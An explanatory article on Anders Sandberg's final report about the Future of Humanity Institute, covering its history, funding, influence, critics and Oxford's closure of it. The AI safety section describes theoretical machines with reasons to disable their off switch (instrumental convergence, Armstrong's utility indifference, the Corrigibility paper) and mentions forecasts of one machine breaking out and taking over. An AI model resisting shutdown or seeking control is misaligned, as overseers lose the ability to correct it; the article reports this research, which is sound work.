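# Anders Sandberg's Final Report on the Future of Humanity Institute and Its Account of the Closure

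## What is the final report, and what institute does it describe?

The final report of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is a 92-page history of a research group that worked at the University of Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. The group studied large questions about humanity's future, especially how it might go wrong. Anders Sandberg, who had been a researcher there since January 2006, wrote the report. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) describes the document as an epitaph, the reverse of a manifesto. It records what FHI was, what its members did and learned, and what they think should come next.

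About a dozen pages of the report tell the institute's history, and the closure takes up about one page. Some thirty more pages cover the research by topic, from human extinction to extraterrestrial intelligence. Shorter chapters cover the concepts the researchers coined, their dealings with the public and the lessons Sandberg draws, including a list of failures and advice for anyone who wants to start another FHI. The last quarter is mostly photographs, including one of a large black rubber duck that researchers could explain their problems to.

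The final report is number 2024-1 in FHI's own series of technical reports, alongside the policy proposals and philosophy papers in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*. It entered Oxford's research archive on 12 April, four days before the closure. The archive record for Future of Humanity Institute (2024) lists the peer review status as "Reviewed (other)", names no reviewer, and places the report under the Faculty of Philosophy, which Sandberg blames for the institute's end.

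Sandberg calls the report an "oral history" from some of FHI's members and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Other former staff gave him input, but the perspective is his, and he expects that they would emphasise different things. Readers should take the warning seriously, since he was writing about a department that had just declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The report's dates, programmes and sums of money can be checked against its 147 footnotes and the funders' own records, which mostly support them. Its claims about motives are much harder to check.

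### The founder, the author and the Faculty

FHI's founder and only director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He and Sandberg are Swedes who both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically extend human abilities and lifespans. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) tells their story in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter that draws on interviews with FHI staff. According to Ough, Bostrom took degrees in subjects including philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and by 2003 was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm and had just finished an exhibition about the brain when he came for his interview in July 2005. He stayed at FHI to the end and has since joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm.

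Two of the ideas that shaped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) are older than the institute. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom described existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A year later, in "Astronomical Waste", he argued that the universe could support an enormous amount of future value, so anyone who judges outcomes by the total good in them should care even more about lowering existential risk than about speeding up progress. Such arguments contributed to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. FHI's closing statement lists both papers among the institute's key works and marks them "pre-FHI".

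Bostrom lacked the money to pay staff. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70m, then the largest gift in its history, and the university used it to set up what is now the Oxford Martin School. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office and got a small share of the money, which Ough says was enough to employ a few people for three years. According to institute folklore, he won Martin over at a dinner, though Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when.

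FHI's position inside Oxford is central to the later quarrel. The institute raised its own money, first from Martin's school and then from companies, research councils and philanthropists, but organisationally it was part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy. Its researchers were university employees under university salary rules. Academics from outside FHI sat on the panels that appointed them, and FHI could use a grant only once the money had reached its account within the Faculty. Bostrom could therefore choose a question, find a funder for it, and still be unable to hire anyone until the administrators had done their part.

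Affiliation with the university also cost FHI money. In 2014 its manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, discussed the costs with Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at the institute. According to Beckstead's notes, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), a researcher cost about £55,000 a year at minimum, including office rent and an £8,000 infrastructure charge paid to the university. Travel, events and a share of the administration brought that to about £77,000.

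### From human enhancement to AI

Sandberg divides the history into early days, maturation and final years. The first major project of the early days was ENHANCE (2006–2008), an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, for which the Oxford team examined drugs and other methods for improving memory and thinking. Sandberg says the team produced the "deliverables" that the grant required while trying to protect space for the questions it cared about more. Money was tight, and he counts only three salaried researchers besides the director. The online *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four research fellows arriving in 2006 alone, so his count may leave out someone paid from another budget.

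The institute's researchers wrote 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007 and had 32 more in preparation. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have done more to meet the terms of grants than to advance the institute's mission.

FHI also worked on subjects less related to enhancement in these years. In 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying the functional structure of a brain into software, and Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a technical roadmap. A conference and an edited book on global catastrophic risks followed in 2008. This class of risks is wider than existential risks because it includes disasters humanity could survive. The book covers asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. AI was only one topic at the conference, which Sandberg treats as a milestone because it helped to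 form an academic community around global catastrophic risks.

By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down. Academics and the public were still interested, but enhancement seemed likely to have only a minor effect over the coming years compared with catastrophic risks and AI, and positions in the academic debate had become fixed. Sandberg continued some research on the ethics of neuroscience while the rest of the institute moved on to other topics.

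He presents this as FHI's normal way of working. Researchers look for an important topic that few others are studying. They get some first results to show that progress is possible, then set research directions and attract able people. Once the field can support itself, they leave it and start on another. This is called field-building, which means turning a neglected question into a research area with its own agenda, people, funding and organisations. FHI chose topics where it thought its own effort would add most to what others were already doing. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, takes the same approach. Toby Ord, one of FHI's first recruits, helped to found that movement.

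The pattern probably looks tidier in retrospect than it was at the time. FHI's work on insurance risk went to another Oxford institute in part because it had never been a natural fit. By Sandberg's account, the largest team FHI ever had left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions, which is different from leaving because its field had matured. The method also depended on steady staff turnover. FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts, and Sandberg estimates that about 30% of them were offered extensions.

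FHI took up AI almost by accident, when the AI chapter of a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009 outgrew the rest. He found the dangers of superintelligent systems, machines far more capable than people, to be a deeper subject than he had expected, especially where such machines might improve themselves. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. FHI had already held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011, where Bostrom's early manuscript circulated among the attendees and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey took up posts in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical AI safety, which is research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended and remain under human control.

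FHI was still small. In late 2012 it had seven full-time researchers, the most it had ever had, according to the LessWrong post *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Beckstead recorded that by April 2014 the institute was paying 12 staff with about £700,000 a year, more than 80% of which came from two large projects. One was evidently a Martin School programme on future technology. The other was a collaboration with the reinsurer Amlin, which worried that insurers all relied on the same few models of catastrophe and might therefore all be wrong at once. Only Bostrom and Dewey could spend nearly all their time on what they thought most important. Funders placed what Ó hÉigeartaigh called fairly substantial constraints on the other researchers.

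After *Superintelligence*, FHI's work on AI widened. Its researchers came to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting developers to adopt it is a separate problem. That problem belongs to AI governance, the study of the policies, institutions and agreements that shape how AI is developed and used. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program, which grew into FHI's largest team and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

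The Research Scholars Programme followed in 2018 under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. FHI often found job applicants too attached to narrow topics, so the programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to explore more widely. Scholarships for Oxford doctoral students began the same year, and FHI also had a biosecurity team by then.

### The money

Sandberg sets out FHI's finances in a single long footnote and a few lines of text. The table puts his figures together.

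| Source | Years | Amount | Share in Sandberg's split for 2005–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin and the Martin School | 2006–2014 | £2.5m | 60% |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | 20% |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76m | 20% |
| European Union (ENHANCE) | 2006–2008 | not stated | none |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | none |
| European Research Council | not stated | €2m | none |
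| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | later than the split |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m | later than the split |

The first three rows add up to about £4.2m, and the percentages roughly follow from them (60, 22 and 18 before rounding). Sandberg names the grants in the next three rows elsewhere in the report but seems to leave them out of the split. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, was distributing a donation from Elon Musk. The European Research Council's grant paid for work on decisions under deep uncertainty. At mid-2010s exchange rates, those two grants come to roughly £2.7m, a little more than the Martin School's whole contribution. Beckstead also mentions a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for work on population ethics, but the footnote does not cover it.

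One possible explanation is that the footnote counts money as FHI spent it, in which case much of the two larger grants would fall after 2016. Another is that it leaves out grants for particular research projects. Sandberg doesn't say. Either way, the 60/20/20 split is a poor guide to who was funding FHI by the middle of the decade. In March 2017, FHI's newest funder described most of the institute's income as academic grants, which were "lumpy and hard to predict".

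That funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker close to effective altruism that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It started in 2016 with £88,922 for FHI to hire Piers Millett to work on biosecurity, then gave £1,620,452 in general support. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), FHI planned to put £1m of the general support into its reserves, so that it could offer people jobs without waiting to hear about the next grant, and to spend the rest on junior staff. In a quarterly report from early 2017, FHI gave the figure as roughly £1.7m, which is the sum of the two grants. FHI was by now one of the larger recipients in its field, receiving about $2m of the roughly $11m in AI-risk grants in Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*.

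Beckstead, who had moved to Open Philanthropy, investigated both the 2017 grant and the much larger one that followed. He considered Bostrom a particularly original thinker and FHI one of the most impressive organisations of its kind. He was close to FHI, having worked there, but he did list reservations. Junior researchers got little attention from senior staff, and Bostrom had done so much of FHI's best work himself that extra money might achieve less than it seemed.

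Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* page for July 2018 lists a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. Sandberg's figure of £13.3m matches an earlier total, £13,328,434, which still appears on the website of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. This is more than three times the total in the 2005–2016 split, for a period about a quarter as long, and Sandberg notes that it was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history.

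He also calls Open Philanthropy's funding "unrestricted". That fits the 2017 grant, but according to the funder's record, the 2018 package was for specific purposes, the largest being Cotton-Barratt's programme, biosecurity research and the governance team. The 2018 total was also an "up to" figure, of which Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25m, roughly £9m, and made the remainder conditional on successful hiring.

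Hiring went well for a while. The Future of Humanity Institute reported growing by a third in 2016, and at its peak, just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff, more than three times as many as in 2014. It also had interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg reproduces a floorplan of its Littlegate House offices from October 2019, which he labels the point of maximal density. Research meetings were standing room only, and he often failed to reach his desk in the morning because someone had drawn him into a conversation. FHI had to keep recruiting to collect the rest of the 2018 grant, but every new appointment had to go through the Faculty, and a large part of the grant was never spent.

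## How well do the report's claims of influence hold up?

FHI never had many more than 40 staff, but Sandberg writes that it invented much of the vocabulary people now use to discuss humanity's future, helped to make AI safety a credible field, and influenced policy in Britain and at the United Nations. He also warns readers about such claims, because FHI was often not the only early actor and many of its outside associates contributed "the lion's share of field building". In this more modest account, which he doesn't always keep to, the institute gave these people a stable place to visit and argue in.

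### Concepts

Sandberg names twelve basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" that he says have become almost commonplace. His own footnotes show that at least three predate FHI. Bostrom published his papers on existential risk and astronomical waste in 2002 and 2003. The 2002 paper also introduced differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The claim is also doubtful for exploratory engineering, which uses established physics to work out what machines that nobody can build yet could do. Eric Drexler made his name with such studies of nanotechnology long before he joined FHI in 2011. In its closing statement, FHI claimed only to have been "involved in the germination" of ideas such as existential risk.

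FHI can fairly claim to have developed ideas that Bostrom brought with him. Others had worried about human extinction before he did, but he added the loss of potential without extinction, as under an unshakeable worldwide tyranny. At FHI in 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord restated the idea in terms of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of that expected value. They also described the opposite, existential hope, as the chance of an event that makes the future much better than anyone had reason to expect.

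Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues for putting safety before speed. Suppose a spacefaring civilisation could last for a billion years. Starting ten million years late would lose about 1% of the total value, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about as much as avoiding a ten-million-year delay. But the argument only works for people who count the happiness of possible future people the same as that of the living, and many philosophers don't.

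The unilateralist's curse did come out of FHI, in a paper that Bostrom and Sandberg wrote with the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas. Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a dangerous virus, and publishing the recipe would do more harm than good. If each laboratory independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One mistake is enough, since nobody can unpublish a recipe, and the risk grows with every additional laboratory. The paper's remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning people hold back from acting alone when others in the same position disagree.

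Some of FHI's best work consists of results, and it's easier to establish who produced a result than who first had an idea. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall asked how large the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−200,000/14,000), or less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 it would still be only about 10%. Humanity's survival may be biased evidence, since nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out, so they also compared their bounds with the survival records of other species. Sandberg considers the result a strong case that most existential risk now comes from human activity.

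His claim that Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) was the first book on existential risk for a wide audience is harder to defend. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, on the science and ethics of human extinction, in 1996. The astronomer Martin Rees followed in 2003 with *Our Final Century*, which was plainly meant for general readers. Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of reaching 2100. Ord's book may be the first popular survey built around Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which stresses lost potential, but that is a much narrower claim.

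### AI safety research

Sandberg is more careful about AI, saying that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community". He gives two theses as examples. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an extremely capable system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to prove theorems would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its job if switched off. Bostrom set out both theses in a 2012 paper. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had presented much of the second argument in 2008, which is consistent with Sandberg's claim that FHI formalized existing discussions.

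The theses counter the hope that a clever enough machine would work out for itself how to behave well. They don't show how likely any particular system is to be dangerous, which depends partly on what people build. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told Ough that the picture of one machine breaking out and taking over the world now looks outmoded, because AI seems to be developing as many separate systems. He thought it a little harsh to call the old forecast a mistake, and said the technology might still develop that way. Within FHI, Drexler also disagreed with the forecast, arguing in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialised AI services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence without any single agent pursuing goals of its own. Sandberg says the book prefigured many later developments, which seems truer of the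 chatbots of 2023 than of the AI agents that companies have sold since.

Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" (2010) is a good example of the institute's technical work. Suppose a machine earns one reward for doing its normal task and another for shutting down when somebody presses its off switch. If the expected reward for the task is higher, the machine has a reason to disable the switch. It has a reason to get someone to press the switch if shutting down has the higher expected reward. Armstrong adjusts the shutdown reward by the difference between the two expected values, so that the expected total is the same either way and the machine gains nothing by interfering.

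Unfortunately, the machine also gains nothing by keeping its off switch working or by fitting one to any new machine it builds. This problem appears in "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper on how to build a system that cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off. Sandberg lists the paper among the strategies FHI researchers explored, but three of its four authors, including the lead author, Nate Soares, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Armstrong was the fourth. The paper found that no proposal, including his, met all of its conditions. He also collaborated with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on his later work on machines that people can safely interrupt.

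Sandberg also says that FHI "pioneered" systematic surveys of AI experts. The British AI researcher Donald Michie had polled computer scientists about the future of their field in the early 1970s, so "revived" might be a better word. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", and many of their respondents had attended conferences that Müller or FHI helped to organise. For a survey released in 2017, Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted a broader group, everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and about a fifth replied. Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

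| Survey | Year of questions | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | about 2061 |
| First repeat | 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| Second repeat | 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

Sandberg writes that later surveys have typically found "shorter and shorter timelines". In Grace's series, almost all of the shortening came in one year, after the release of ChatGPT. The earliest survey in the table isn't strictly comparable with Grace's, because it was about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, while Grace asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

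*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out in a review of forecasting methods that wording matters a great deal in these surveys. In 2023, Grace's group also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. That sounds like nearly the same question, but the date for an even chance was 2116 instead of 2047. The review also warns that optimists about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers. Sandberg himself doubts that the surveys work as forecasts and values them mainly as a record of what the field believes. They did make it hard to dismiss fear of an AI catastrophe as FHI's private worry, because in 2016 the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. FHI shares the credit for that survey with Yale and AI Impacts, a research project that Grace had helped to start in 2014.

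### Governance and policy

Sandberg writes that by 2017 AI governance had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". The home is easiest to confirm, since Allan Dafoe's programme was there and published its research agenda in 2018. In earlier theoretical work at FHI, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race in which each team can go faster by taking less care and the winner takes everything. Disaster was more likely in the model when there were more teams or more hostility between them, as one would expect. It was also more likely when teams knew more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

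The programme's best-known early publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), had 26 authors from 14 institutions, including FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the AI company OpenAI. It examined how criminals and governments might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda, and urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing. Sandberg twice calls the paper influential but doesn't name anyone who acted differently because of it.

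By Sandberg's account, GovAI has become one of the leading institutions in its field since leaving Oxford in 2021, and the field has grown from one small team into a network of think tanks and research institutes. Its early members have moved closer to the decisions they used to study. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who appears in Sandberg's photograph of the 2017 launch, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. This is probably the best evidence that FHI affected how governments handle AI, though any such effect came through people who had left.

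Most of Sandberg's evidence on policy shows that policymakers listened to FHI, which does not establish that FHI changed their decisions. He names eight FHI researchers whom the UK Parliament invited to present their work. He says that the UN invited Bostrom to address its 70th General Assembly; Ough describes this October 2015 event as a briefing to a UN committee. The Paymaster General, a British minister, spoke favourably of *Future Proof* (2021), a report on the country's resilience to extreme risks. FHI staff wrote it with several outsiders, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a separate think tank, published it.

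Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly in 2021 while speaking about climate change, but he did not take up the book's priorities. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. Something similar happened to the estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, from a Martin School programme linked to FHI, that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. It described what technology might be able to do, but people often repeated it as a forecast of unemployment. Sandberg calls it "widely cited (and misunderstood)".

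Some of FHI's work came closer to policy decisions. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report, and several junior researchers spent time in government on secondment. During the pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that provided analysis for officials from several governments. But Sandberg doesn't identify a law, budget or treaty that would have been different without FHI. Ough writes in the magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI "helped shape government biosecurity policies", also without giving an example. Advisers often can't point to their effect on a decision, so FHI may have had real influence, but the evidence shows only that it had access to decision-makers.

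Sandberg ranks a paper on the pandemic by Jan Brauner and colleagues (2021) among the ten "most widely referenced" that *Science* has ever published. The paper compared how well different government measures had reduced transmission in 41 countries during the first wave. It found large effects from closing schools and universities and from limiting gatherings to ten people, and a smaller additional effect from stay-at-home orders. The ranking looks wrong, and Sandberg gives no source for it. *Science* also published Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's "Judgment under Uncertainty", each of which has tens of thousands of citations, far more than Brauner's paper. Perhaps Sandberg meant mentions in the news and on social media, where papers about COVID-19 received exceptional attention.

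### Where the people went

According to Ough, dozens of former FHI staff now work at AI companies, in think tanks and in government. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the malicious-use report, left for OpenAI in 2018 and stayed until 2024. In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI models. Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Ord and Fin Moorhouse joined Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. It is based in Oxford but has no link to the university. Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* page lists new work by him as late as January 2026.

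FHI's share of the credit for Jan Leike's work is hard to judge. After a period at the institute, he helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Ough notes that every major large language model relies on this method. But Leike did that work at DeepMind, with colleagues there and at OpenAI, and later led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. FHI has a stronger claim to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, because Owain Evans helped to create it while he was still at the institute.

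FHI also looked for people who already cared about its questions, so many of them would probably have ended up in similar jobs anyway. Ough's own estimate is modest. He thinks that without FHI, the world would still have developed AI governance and asked whether digital minds could have feelings, but later and with fewer experts. Nobody can check this, but it fits the shared authorship of much of FHI's work better than the word "invented" does.

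In a personal blog post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg suggests that people easily overlook the institute's value as a meeting place. Newcomers met each other there and picked up ideas and unwritten knowledge, but citation counts would miss most of that.

### Admirers and critics

The fullest case for FHI from a former member is Moorhouse's. Under a forum post sharing Sandberg's report, he listed fourteen insights for which he thought FHI could claim significant credit. Besides the concepts already described, they include:

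- Moral trade: people with different moral views can strike bargains that each side thinks improve the world.
- The reversal test: someone who opposes raising a human trait such as intelligence should explain why lowering it would be bad too, or else suspect a bias towards the status quo.
- A proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found any aliens. Once the calculation includes the full uncertainty about how often life and intelligence arise, an empty galaxy stops being surprising.

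Moorhouse called FHI "staggeringly influential; more than many realise". He noted that Bostrom hadn't coined the phrase "existential risk" but had given it a principled meaning. He believed FHI had made the first serious research effort on AI governance, and he claimed less for its work on biosecurity and digital minds.

Some of FHI's harshest critics agree that its ideas spread, and consider that the problem. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports that the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, called FHI's work a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". Andrew Anthony's *Observer* article on the institute's legacy used the second phrase in its headline. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against the genetic enhancement of people, had criticised Bostrom since at least 2006. In Biopolitical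 Times' *End of the Future of Humanity*, the group welcomed the closure and called effective altruism, longtermism, enhancement and transhumanism "pernicious ideologies".

The charge of eugenics rests partly on an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, nine years before FHI opened, and partly on the institute's research. FHI did study ways of producing more capable people, and some of that work continued after the enhancement programme wound down. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score out of ten might one day add about 11 IQ points. In papers going back to 2005, Bostrom has argued that individuals and parents should make such decisions for themselves, whereas twentieth-century eugenics relied on state coercion. His argument addresses coercion but not the worry that many free choices, all pushing the same way, could still lead to some people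 being valued less.

In *Death in academia* (2024), an article for the Marxist paper *Weekly Worker*, Paul Demarty argues that nobody can put a probability on nuclear war centuries ahead without also predicting what kinds of states will exist by then, and he likens the attempt to numerology. This is a fair criticism of figures such as Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, which is a considered personal judgement. It has much less force against the bound on natural extinction, which rests on a long record of survival. FHI researchers Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg had seen part of the problem in 2010, when they pointed out that if experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that their calculation contains a mistake is usually far higher.

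Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, thinks much of the institute's work was poor and perhaps harmful. She told Ough that FHI treated dangers such as AI and pandemics separately when it should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce them all. On this view, better protective equipment for the next pandemic does not address the factory farms that make outbreaks more likely. FHI people usually reply that looking at underlying causes is reasonable but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institute. Baum has a higher opinion of the work's quality, and credits Bostrom and FHI with backing up their public prominence with substantial research, unlike some famous writers on societal collapse.

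FHI's warnings may also have helped to bring on what it feared. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, praised *Superintelligence* in 2015 as the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Ough wonders whether executives like him would have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom and Sandberg both say it's too early to tell whether FHI did good, though Bostrom thinks it helped humanity to start deliberating about these things sooner. Sandberg also concedes to the critics in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, though not in the final report, that FHI's members developed a shared picture of the world and the future that may have needed "more constant challenge".

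## How does the report explain the closure?

Sandberg blames the closure on "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His account takes up two paragraphs without footnotes near the end of the history, with more details in a remark about a grant, a photo caption and an appendix on FHI's mission statements. He writes that FHI liked to move fast and change direction, while the organisation around it had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Lead researchers and many junior ones left, and FHI couldn't replace them. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

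Much of Sandberg's evidence shows that Oxford's ordinary procedures were slow or didn't suit FHI. Less of it shows that somebody decided to stop the institute from doing something. Any unusual group might struggle with a large university's procedures, but a deliberate decision to block its work needs an explanation.

### Friction

One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty took that many, after both the funder and the university had approved it. In a forum discussion of Sandberg's report, the former FHI administrator Carrick Flynn confirmed the number and said he had handled the emails himself. At five minutes each, they would take more than three working days. Neither Sandberg nor Flynn gives the size of the grant or says how many emails other Oxford groups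 need for the same job. The process was evidently terrible, but the story doesn't show that anyone wanted to keep the money from FHI.

Hiring was a bigger problem. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior appointment for anyone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. This was a serious handicap because FHI wanted computer scientists and mathematicians as well as philosophers. FHI also struggled to hire people without a conventional academic record, which he says practically blocked it from hiring some candidates from under-represented groups. These rules did real damage, but he doesn't claim that the Faculty made them with FHI in mind. He doesn't claim that the regulations that kept staff out of FHI's nap room in 2021 were aimed at FHI either.

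Frustration with Oxford began before the freeze. Sandberg reprints a 2018 poem in which Bostrom calls the university a "big creaky wheel" that takes a thousand years to turn. Bostrom also writes rather fondly of Oxford, saying that its inefficiency left hiding places where fragile things could grow, and that FHI was one of them.

### The freeze

The clearest cases of obstruction are the freeze and the later decision not to renew contracts. Sandberg gives no reason for either. The freeze may have an innocent explanation, because its date fits the university-wide recruitment freeze that Oxford introduced in April 2020 to save money during the pandemic. According to BBC News' *Coronavirus*, the vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, told staff that the savings measures would last for an initial 12 months and might not be enough.

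But the rules that Oxford University (2020) issued did not apply to posts in grades 1 to 10 that external grants paid for in full, which should have exempted many of FHI's researchers. Ough dates FHI's freeze to late 2020, months after the general one, and it was still restricting the institute in 2022. The pandemic rules are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though in them Oxford did ask departments to look harder at what grants might cost them, which may have made the Faculty warier of a large institute that depended on grants.

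Ough reports that negotiations occasionally eased the freeze for short periods. A list of Open Philanthropy grants also includes $3,121,861 for FHI's research scholars, under a title dated 2021. Either the Faculty made an exception for this money or FHI had arranged it before the freeze began.

A hiring freeze does little harm at first to a department of permanent professors, but FHI was much more exposed because it used two- and three-year contracts. If an institute has 40 people on such contracts, recruits nobody for three years and extends 30% of the contracts (roughly Sandberg's estimate of FHI's usual rate), it ends up with 12 people. This is only an illustration, since FHI had several long-serving researchers and may have extended more contracts than usual, but it shows how a freeze could empty FHI without the Faculty dismissing anyone. By June 2022, according to Ough, FHI's headcount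 had fallen back to its 2017 level.

Both friction and obstruction kept FHI from spending all of its 2018 grant. Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments, and then the freezes, but he doesn't say how much money went unspent or how much of it was due to each. A commenter in the forum discussion assumed that FHI had at least £10m in the bank in 2020, but it may never have held that much. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes a commitment of £6m up front, with further funds earmarked for recruiting staff, which fits the hiring condition in Open Philanthropy's record. Some of the "unspent" grant may therefore never have left the funder. In that case, FHI still lost the use of the money, but the Faculty wasn't holding it.

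Sandberg says twice that GovAI left in 2021 to escape bureaucracy, blaming the Faculty the first time and the university the second. GovAI gave another reason when it left. According to its *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, but the university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his holding both. The team had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because it would have "much lower administrative overhead", and most of GovAI's members already worked at other institutions.

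The announcement may understate the team's frustration, since a departing team has good reason to be polite about its host. Leaving certainly helped GovAI, which raised $3.8m in 2021, when FHI was under a fundraising freeze. GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that independence had made it more flexible in hiring, fundraising and running its operations. But bureaucracy looks more like a background reason for leaving than the trigger, and a university might have sensible objections to sharing a research director with an AI company. The team also stayed close to FHI, since GovAI relaunched in the same building and Garfinkel remained an FHI research fellow.

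The weakest piece of evidence is the website. Sandberg mentions in an appendix that FHI lost the ability to update it in 2022, so the institute's 2020 mission statement was its last. He doesn't say why. The cause could have been another restriction, or just a technical problem at an institute that was running out of staff.

### What FHI got wrong

About forty pages after he blames the Faculty, Sandberg describes FHI's own failures. He says it didn't put enough into university politics or the ordinary socialising that might have given it a stable relationship with the Faculty. Several times it made "serious missteps" with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take a message. It also kept the informal habits of a small group for too long. A bigger staff needed more structure and delegation, and in his opinion FHI "somewhat failed" to provide them.

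This list is fairly frank but vague. Sandberg describes none of the missteps and doesn't say whether any of them came before the freeze. He prints a statement from Bostrom that may give some idea of the tone, since it contrasts "the caliber of our people" with that of typical university administrators. Bostrom was praising FHI's operations staff, including Tanya Singh, who worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end. Flynn confirmed those hours in the forum discussion but had mixed feelings about celebrating them, because such sacrifices had badly damaged people's health, family lives and sometimes careers. If FHI could only keep going this way, it had an organisational problem, whoever caused it.

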